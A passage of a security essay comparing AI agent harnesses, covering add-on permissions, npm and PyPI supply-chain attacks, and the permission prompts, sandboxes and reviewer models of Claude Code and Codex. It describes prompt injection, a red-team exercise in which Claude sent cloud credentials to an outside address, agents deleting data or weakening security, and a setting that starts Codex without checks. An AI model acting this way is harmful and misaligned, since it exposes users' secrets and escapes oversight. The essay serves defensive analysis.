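Central removal would fill the most obvious gap, since ClawHub cannot switch off a skill that is already installed. A harness could download a short list of known malicious add-ons at startup and refuse to load them, without revealing what the user has installed. But this would work less well than in a browser. When a user uninstalls an extension, Chrome also undoes its proxy settings and stops its background scripts, though it can't retrieve stolen data. An agent's add-on may have scheduled a task outside the harness, as some of the fake updaters on ClawHub did, and refusing to load the add-on would not stop that task.

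Narrow permissions work in Chrome because extensions act mostly through functions the browser provides, and many need only a few of them. A general agent, however, is useful because it can run commands that nobody listed in advance. Chrome doesn't show a separate warning for a permission that a stronger one already covers, and shell access would cover nearly every other permission on an agent's list.

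But many add-ons don't need a shell. A local MCP server that reports the weather could run in its own container, with access to only one network address and none of the user's files. Skills are harder to confine because they are written instructions and don't run as a separate process. A harness could restrict the agent's tools while a skill is in use, but the skill's text stays in the prompt and may still influence the model after the task is finished. Add-ons with a broad job would still have broad rights, as password managers do in a browser.

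Agents have no counterpart to isolated worlds, the most successful barrier in Carlini and colleagues' tests. In Chrome, isolated worlds let an extension read a hostile page without the page's code running as part of the extension, but an agent that reads the page is exposed to prompt injection.

Chromium limits the damage a faulty extension can do by using code that controls the extension's access to the user's data. None of the browser's protections depend on a small core, and Chromium is huge. A harness that controlled access in the same way would need more code than Pi has now, but far less than a browser.

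Maintainers who want to restrict add-ons would do well to start early. Three-quarters of the Firefox extensions that Barth and colleagues studied relied on needlessly powerful functions. Mozilla took another seven years to drop the old system, and every add-on that nobody had rewritten stopped working. The thousands of packages in Pi's catalogue may already rely on rights that a later permission system would have to take away.

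## npm packages and the cost of trusting many small parts

People install Pi and many of its add-ons through npm, where a package usually brings others with it, whereas a browser extension usually reaches its user as one package from one publisher. The author of an npm package lists the packages it needs, called direct dependencies, and those may need further packages, called transitive or indirect dependencies. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dom-typer, which needs two other packages, one of which needs two more, so a developer who installs dom-typer gets five packages.

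*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) explains that JavaScript has no barrier between the packages in a program, so each can do whatever the program can, including opening files and using the network. A package could also contain a script that npm ran with the user's permissions during installation, before the developer had used any of the package's code.

### Small packages, large totals

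Many npm packages are only a few lines long. Express, a popular framework for web servers, relied on 47 other packages when Zimmermann and colleagues studied it, while the core of Spring, a Java framework, relied on ten. Few people read all the packages they install, even though a ten-line package takes only a minute to read, and the author of each one can publish a new version at any time. A count of a harness's own lines, like those published for NanoClaw, leaves out the code in the packages it relies on.

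Individual small packages don't seem to be safer either. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) classes 17.92% of npm packages as trivial and reports that they are about as vulnerable as larger ones.

Larger packages can add up to as much outside code. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. On average, the npm projects directly depended on 31 packages and had 84 dependencies in total. Java projects directly depended on only five but had 80 in total. Python projects had only ten in total, so long lists of dependencies are not inevitable.

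### 79 packages and 39 maintainers

Zimmermann and colleagues measured npm in April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, who can publish new versions. The number of maintainers matters more than the number of packages for the risk of a stolen account, because one person may publish dozens of small packages from a single account.

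*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) gives newer figures, based on the reconstructed dependencies of 20,000 projects between September 2022 and September 2023.

| Study | What the figure describes | Packages brought in |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Mean of all npm packages, 2018 | 79 in total |
| He and colleagues | Median of 10,000 popular npm packages | 3 direct, 11 indirect |
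| He and colleagues | Median of 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm | 11 direct, 150 indirect |
| He and colleagues | The same GitHub projects, with development tools | 23 direct, 848 indirect |
| Arafat | Mean of 50 popular npm projects, with development tools | 31 direct, 53 indirect |

These figures can't show a trend because the samples differ. For example, He and colleagues left out projects without dependencies. A few huge packages also pull up the means. The popular packages in the second row had a mean of 66 indirect dependencies, six times the median. A typical package therefore probably brings in far fewer other packages than the 2018 average suggests, while a finished application may bring in many more. There seems to be no newer count of maintainers.

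### A stranger takes over event-stream

The event-stream package helps programs handle streams of data. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* reports that the package had about two million downloads a week in 2018. Its volunteer maintainer, Dominic Tarr, was doing little more than merging other people's changes. *Stamping on eventstream* recounts that a user called right9ctrl offered to take over in September 2018, and Tarr gave them the publishing rights.

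On 9 September the new maintainer released a version with an extra dependency, flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the hidden code became active only when the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, built a release of their app. It then added code to the app that stole the private keys of customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Someone who read all of event-stream would have seen only one more small dependency. The attacker had encrypted the hostile part and disguised it as test data.

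Discovering the malicious code took ten weeks and depended on luck. The code drew attention because it used an outdated encryption function. A user named Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency on 20 November, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*, and npm's security team heard about it six days later. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts downloads before discovery at eight million, though hardly any of the machines that downloaded the code were targets.

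npm removed the malicious releases and took over event-stream itself. Copay's developers confirmed that they had shipped the code in several versions of the app, and customers had to stop opening those versions. Microsoft's *Blocking malicious event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* (2018) reports that Visual Studio Code also blocked affected extensions. Malicious code from npm had thus already reached an editor's add-ons in 2018.

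Zimmermann and colleagues found that 5,466 packages depended on event-stream, directly or indirectly, and that 1,165 other packages had at least as many dependents, so the attacker had many other possible targets.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, the attackers behind Shai-Hulud automated the takeover of npm packages. They used compromised maintainer accounts to add an installation script to popular packages. When a developer installed one, the script searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found an npm publishing key, it could add itself to every package that key controlled and reach the developers who installed those packages, without further work by the attackers.

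GitHub, which runs npm, says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it learned of the worm on 14 September. It gives no date for the first infected package, so its account doesn't show how long discovery took. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads containing known traces of the worm.

Removing packages did not recover stolen keys. In its 2025 alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told developers to require phishing-resistant login on all their accounts, remove GitHub applications they didn't need and check their stored secrets.

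### TeamPCP and LiteLLM

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP attacked tools developers use to check their code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from the security scanner Trivy, on 19 March, to an npm worm called CanisterWorm and then to other tools. On 23 March the group compromised Visual Studio Code extensions from the security company Checkmarx, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The next day the group compromised LiteLLM, which gives programs access to hundreds of language models.

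LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, which the developers used to scan their own software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the Python counterpart of npm. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. The malicious versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

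The first version appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack 69 minutes later because a mistake in the malware crashed their system. The attackers then flooded the public report with automated comments and used a hijacked maintainer account to close it.

LiteLLM's developers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, after about three hours. Three hours is more plausible, because 40 minutes would mean PyPI blocked them half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware.

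The attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Some of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM, since agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed it as a transitive dependency. Customers who used the official Docker image were safe because its developers had pinned the dependencies.

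LiteLLM's developers and PyPI deleted the two versions the same day. The developers also replaced the maintainers' credentials, called in Google's Mandiant security team and released no new versions until 30 March. Users had to replace every key and password on an affected machine. In August, Australian authorities charged two alleged members of TeamPCP. Waqas (2026) reports in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* that the attacks exposed more than 500,000 credentials.

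Malware could also survive a clean-up by altering a coding agent's configuration files, as one skill from Guo and colleagues' collection did with Claude Code. LiteLLM's incident report mentions a file that the second version left in the user's Python installation, but no changes to coding-agent settings. The report covers only LiteLLM, and the other attacks of 2026 may have changed those settings, so it would be wise to check them when cleaning up after one of those attacks.

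LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system after March, with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October, the new system built, signed and published another malicious version. As with Cyberhaven's extension, the valid signature did not protect users. LiteLLM (2026) does not name the attacker.

### What the registry and npm now do

GitHub's first reforms were meant to make publishing rights harder to steal. Under its September 2025 plan, developers who publish from their own machines must use two-factor login, and publishing tokens expire after seven days. GitHub also urged maintainers to adopt trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from an approved build service, so the maintainer has no long-lived publishing key for malware to steal.

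According to GitHub (2026), maintainers have been able since May to make npm hold each new release until someone approves it with a second login factor, but they have to turn this on themselves. Since June, npm has also frozen publishing from influential accounts for 72 hours after a change of e-mail address or the use of a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react. None of these measures would have stopped right9ctrl, who received the publishing rights from their owner and could have approved the malicious release.

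Other changes protect developers when they install packages. npm version 12 blocks installation scripts unless the user approves them. This should inconvenience few people, because only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). Since July, Dependabot, which proposes package updates on GitHub, has waited until a release is at least three days old before suggesting it. It still proposes security fixes immediately.

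### Lockfiles and waiting periods

A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones, so that later installations get the same code. Application developers can protect themselves this way until they generate a new lockfile. But He and colleagues point out that a developer who publishes an npm package cannot pass the lockfile on to people who use the package as a dependency.

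Pinning only direct dependencies does much less. He and colleagues simulated this for their 20,000 projects over a year. The average number of dependency links through which a new release could arrive automatically fell by 1%, from 432 to 428. The average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7, because fixes no longer arrived automatically. In projects with at least 498 dependencies, pinning could increase exposure to malicious updates, because npm may have to install several versions of the same package, each with its own unpinned dependencies.

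The simulation assumed that developers never updated their pinned packages by hand, so it shows the worst case for exposure to old vulnerabilities. It still suggests that a developer who pins a dozen packages and leaves hundreds of others free to change gains little. Coordinated pinning would work better. He and his colleagues calculate that pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass on their complete lists of pinned dependencies, the reduction could reach 75%.

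A waiting period is simpler. Three days would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases, which the registry or the developers removed within a day, but would not have stopped event-stream. For most fixes, the delay also adds little to the time a package is vulnerable. Robinson and colleagues found that a vulnerability had typically been in a package for almost five years before a fix appeared. But three days can matter once attackers know about the flaw, which is a good reason for Dependabot's exception.

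A waiting period works only if someone finds the malware before it ends. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack because its researchers ran the new version on the first morning. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on scanners and on people who analyse new releases for a living. Dependabot's wait applies only to the updates it proposes, so a developer who runs an ordinary install command can still get a release that is minutes old.

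### Attacks since the reforms

GitHub has not published an estimate of how many attacks its changes prevented, and large attacks have continued. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread through more than 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the count at 400, which is still not far below the number GitHub removed after the first Shai-Hulud attack. A month later, npm's malware scanning missed a known Shai-Hulud program in four releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

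These attacks show gaps in the reforms but don't prove that the reforms failed. Some were optional or had only just come into force, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. Trent (2026) warns in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that a worm can also start from the short-lived credentials used in trusted publishing. An attacker who controls the build service while it is publishing doesn't need a permanent key.

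Attackers have also found ways around the block on installation scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package whose malicious code started only when a program used it. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm on both npm and PyPI, from the same month, that also waited for ordinary code to run. Attackers may be responding to npm's new default, but the evidence is weak because the event-stream attacker had already avoided installation scripts in 2018. The block still helps people who install a package and never run it.

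### Few dependencies in the core, many in the add-ons

One attack didn't affect LiteLLM because it had one fewer dependency. In May 2026, attackers put malware into more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, including the official one for using Mistral's language models. LiteLLM connects to Mistral, but its developers had written their own code for this instead of installing the package, so their users had nothing to detect or repair.

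A harness with few dependencies offers its users the same protection, which is a security benefit of minimalism. In the sample studied by Robinson and colleagues, packages without dependencies made up 38.7% of the total but accounted for only 5.8% of the distinct known vulnerabilities. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the researchers counted vulnerable code even if a program never ran it.

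Having fewer dependencies also creates work for the maintainers, who have to find and fix the flaws in any code they write to replace a package. Writing their own code is reasonable for a few web requests to Mistral, but a poor choice for something like encryption, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice.

Add-ons from npm can quickly undo the benefit. Suppose a Pi user installs ten extensions, each with three direct and eleven indirect dependencies, the medians for popular npm packages. The user could be trusting as many as 150 additional packages, including the extensions, or fewer if the extensions share some dependencies. All of them would run with the user's full rights, even if Pi's maintainers had carefully chosen and pinned the core's dependencies. Blocking installation scripts would not help much, because Pi loads the extensions' code the next time it starts.

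The risk from dependencies varies by type of add-on. A skill that contains only text has no npm dependencies, but it can still include instructions for the user to install a malicious helper, as skills on ClawHub did by listing fake prerequisites. An MCP server may have hundreds of dependencies, but the harness can run it in a container, as NanoClaw does. A container would have kept the malicious LiteLLM version away from the keys in the vault.

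## Large harnesses with built-in permissions

Pi's users have to arrange their own isolation, and NanoClaw's users get a container but still have to review changes to the program that starts it. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, come with permission checks, sandboxes and settings that an employer can enforce. These protections restrict the model's own commands much more than they restrict the code in add-ons.

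### What runs without a question

Claude Code originally asked the user before most actions that edited files, ran shell commands or used the network. Users can still choose this "Manual mode". Since version 2.1.283, however, new terminal and VS Code sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic describes roughly this order:

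1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
2. It lets the model read files and edit those in the working folder, with exceptions for protected files and for the first read outside that folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the model learns the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code starts asking the user again.

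By default, the classifier blocks downloading and running outside code, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install a project's listed dependencies, so it offers little protection from a hijacked npm release.

Codex instead starts by limiting what commands can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, the operating system lets commands write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and blocks their network access. The same limits apply to programs that a command starts, such as Git or a package manager. Codex asks the user when a command needs more access. The project's Git records and Codex's own settings folders are read-only, which makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own restrictions.

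Claude Code has a similar sandbox for shell commands, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. On a new installation, Codex therefore relies mainly on its sandbox's fixed limits, while Claude Code relies mainly on a model's judgement. The sandbox is more predictable because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command, but it also blocks harmless commands that need the network.

### Evidence on permission prompts

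Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company says approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve just as many requests if 93% of them were harmless. A better measure would be how often users approve harmful requests, which the figure doesn't show. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Interrupting can work during a long editing job, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a password.

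More direct evidence of carelessness comes from inside OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection. One settings file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off. These users worked at an AI company, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain all of their carelessness.

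This supports Zechner's remark that users turn off permission prompts to get work done, though Trębacz and colleagues give no percentage either. Both companies published this evidence while promoting a replacement for the prompts, and neither set of observations comes from an independent study.

Users might read permission prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them. When Anthropic added its sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%, because Claude Code no longer had to ask about commands that stayed inside the sandbox. At that rate, someone who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer 16, and could plausibly read them all.

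### When a second model answers

OpenAI's alternative to prompts is Auto-review, an optional mode in which a separate agent decides whether an action may leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so the user hears about only three.

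The reviewer's approval rate of about 99% can't be compared with the 93% rate of Claude Code's users to judge which is more lenient. OpenAI's researchers measured the reviewer on requests that people had already approved, so its rate shows how rarely it rejects such requests.

The researchers tested the reviewer's safety on artificial cases. It stopped 90.3% of those in which an agent went further than its task required, for example by deleting data or weakening security. It also stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included injections with other goals, such as tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%, though they considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. Anthropic says its classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions. The companies used different tests, so we can't tell from these results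 which reviewer is better, but both let some harmful actions through.

With automatic review, the user spends less time judging individual commands and more on setting limits beforehand and checking the result. Claude Code's classifier takes into account limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long session. A user who needs a lasting prohibition has to write it as a rule.

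Anthropic has also tried to protect the classifier from prompt injection. Claude Code doesn't send the classifier the contents of files and web pages that the model has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier still receives the user's messages, which normally help it distinguish an authorised action from an attack.

That becomes a weakness if an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated trials. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user. Someone who pastes a stranger's setup instructions into an agent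 takes a similar risk.

### The same add-ons in a large harness

Claude Code's protections for the user depend on which part of an add-on is running. In the table below, a hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as before a tool call.

| What runs in Claude Code | Permission checks | Shell sandbox, if turned on | A container around the whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
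| A skill's script, started by the model from the shell | Apply | Covers it | Covers it |
| The code of a local MCP server | Do not apply | Does not cover it | Covers it |
| A plugin's hook | Do not apply | Does not cover it | Covers it |
| The code of a remote MCP server | Do not apply | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |

A large harness can help considerably with a bad skill. If the agent tried to download and run one of ClawHavoc's fake helper programs, Pi would run the command, Claude Code's classifier should block it, and Codex would have to ask for network access first. None of the three would protect a user who pasted the command into their own terminal. Built-in protections don't guarantee good results, though. Codex scored poorly on attacks through skills in *HarnessSafe*.

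A large harness helps much less against a hostile local MCP server. Anthropic says that local servers and hooks run with the user's full access, outside the shell sandbox. Bolin described the same gap in Codex. Both harnesses can check the model's request to use a tool, but that check doesn't control what the server does with the request, as postmark-mcp showed, or what the server does when it hasn't been called. Codex always asks before using an MCP tool whose author has marked it as destructive, which helps only if the author labels the tool honestly.

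Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, originally ran local MCP servers isolated inside a virtual machine. Its developers moved them out because the servers were harder to audit there and broke when the virtual machine changed, and because some needed other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software that users install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. The maintainers of a small harness would face the same difficulties with isolation.

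Claude Code's users can still isolate everything themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes containers, virtual machines and a "sandbox runtime" that confines the whole program, including its hooks and local MCP servers. The runtime is a test version, and the user has to list the folders and network addresses that Claude Code needs. Confining add-ons is therefore much the same job in Claude Code as in Pi, though Claude Code gives the user a more convenient starting point.

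Some add-ons can also weaken the permission system. According to Anthropic, a user can install a "mod" that approves tool calls for them. On a personal installation, the mod's approval can override even a user's rule forbidding the action. On a machine with company-managed settings, the rule still applies by default. Even personal users who write careful rules therefore have to trust every mod of this kind, just as Pi users have to trust extensions that can decide whether to trust a project.

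### Plugins and the people who check them

A Claude Code plugin can combine skills, hooks and MCP servers in one installation. Anthropic has two main catalogues for plugins, which it handles differently:

| Catalogue | Review | Automatic updates |
|---|---|---|
| Official marketplace | Anthropic chooses what to include | On |
| Community marketplace | Automated validation and safety screening | Off |
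| Other people's marketplaces | Depends on whoever runs them | Off unless the user or an administrator turns them on |

Each entry in the community marketplace points to one exact version of the plugin's code, so a publisher can't change what users install by uploading something new. Pinning also means that old flaws can remain. Official plugins instead receive fixes automatically, but a harmful version that reached the catalogue could spread the same way, as the hijacked Cyberhaven extension did.

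Kapner (2026) argues in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, that the plugin system has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox for running plugins. This is a fair description of third-party marketplaces that users add, but it overlooks Anthropic's screening of its own marketplaces. Kapner is also right that a plugin's hooks and servers have no built-in sandbox.

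Anthropic warns that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges, that it doesn't control what they contain, and that it "can't verify that they work as intended". Before installation, Claude Code usually lists the skills, hooks and servers a plugin will add. For some marketplaces, it can show only a notice that it will identify them during installation. It also installs any other plugins the chosen one requires and lists them afterwards. The lists help users see what kinds of parts a plugin has, but not whether its code is safe.

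Anthropic reviews remote services and other connectors before listing them in its directory, but does not audit the security of any MCP server. It advises people to write their own servers or use those from providers they trust. If a project comes with MCP servers, Claude Code normally asks the user about them separately. This alerts the user to servers that a stranger has added, but the user must still decide whether to trust them.

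Vendors could take on more of this work. Cursor, which makes a competing code editor, says it reviews every plugin submitted to its marketplace and may remove those whose authors don't fix reported problems.

### Settings that an employer can enforce

Large harnesses offer the most to people whose employer manages the software. An administrator can require Claude Code's shell sandbox, restrict which marketplaces employees may add, limit MCP servers and turn off the mode that skips permission prompts. Employees can't override these rules. OpenAI lets administrators restrict Codex's network access and decide who or what may review approval requests.

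One specialist can thus make decisions for hundreds of developers, who might otherwise make them separately and inconsistently. Somebody still has to understand the settings. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code has no file restrictions when first installed, and says the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything. A harness with several permission modes and a separate sandbox may protect users better than Pi, but users will find it harder to know exactly what it protects.

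Companies can also watch for problems once an add-on is running. OpenAI says that when its security software reports unusual activity by Codex, an AI agent reads the original request, tool calls, approval decisions and network blocks, and passes its analysis to the security team. Other organisations can export similar records from Codex, but the export is off by default. A person working alone could turn it on, though few would have anywhere to send the records or anyone to check them.

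Isolation can make this monitoring harder. Companies testing Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company may have to choose between limiting what an agent can reach and seeing everything it does.

### Project files that acted too early

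Like Pi, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts an unfamiliar folder. Before version 1.0.111, however, a flaw let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said yes. The user only had to start Claude Code in a hostile project. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10.

Pi had a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-54325, before its maintainers added project trust. Its severity score was only 4.4, but opening a hostile project could have had much the same result in either harness.

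GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a second Claude Code flaw, in which Yarn, a JavaScript package installer, could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog. Anthropic says researchers reported three flaws of this general type between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each case, the harness handled something from the folder before the user had agreed to trust it.

Each time, Anthropic's developers fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's own configuration. In current versions, rules that would give the agent more freedom take effect only after the user consents, while rules that only restrict it apply immediately. The dialog also lists the permissions the project would add. If a project's settings turn on an outside plugin that the user doesn't have, Claude Code won't load it until the user installs it.

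These flaws suggest that a large company's product can contain the same mistakes as a small harness. Every feature that reads project files at startup is another place where the order can go wrong, and a larger harness tends to have more such features. But a popular product with a formal programme for reporting flaws also attracts more researchers, so counting published flaws would be a poor way to compare it with Pi.

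The vendor had a clearer advantage in delivering the fixes. People who used Claude Code's standard automatic updates received both without reading an advisory. But they also accept frequent changes to a tool with access to their files. Such changes were one of Zechner's complaints about Claude Code.

### What users can inspect

Users of a large harness depend on the vendor's judgement more than users of a small one, partly because they can check less of the harness themselves. OpenAI has published the code for Codex's reviewer, and Anthropic has published the code for its sandbox. But models decide whether to block or allow an action, and nobody can read a model line by line, the way Saltzer and Schroeder recommended checking protection mechanisms. In many Claude Code sessions, the review takes place on Anthropic's servers. Users can test how it behaves, but they can't keep a version they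 have tested.

This also has advantages. Anthropic can improve a server-side reviewer for everyone at once. If something goes wrong, it can switch auto mode off remotely, and new sessions then go back to asking the user. Pi has no comparable service, so its users would have to choose and maintain a reviewer themselves.

Anthropic's experience also offers some support for keeping security code small. The company reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, while a proxy its own developers wrote for Claude Cowork failed. The proxy checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it, so a hostile file could get the agent to send documents to an attacker's account at an approved address. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried the session's own credentials. Its engineers concluded that the weakest layer is "the one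 you built yourself" and concentrated their reviews on the newer code around the established software. A small harness that leaves isolation to a well-tested container has less custom security code to get wrong, provided its maintainers turn the container on and run the add-ons inside it.
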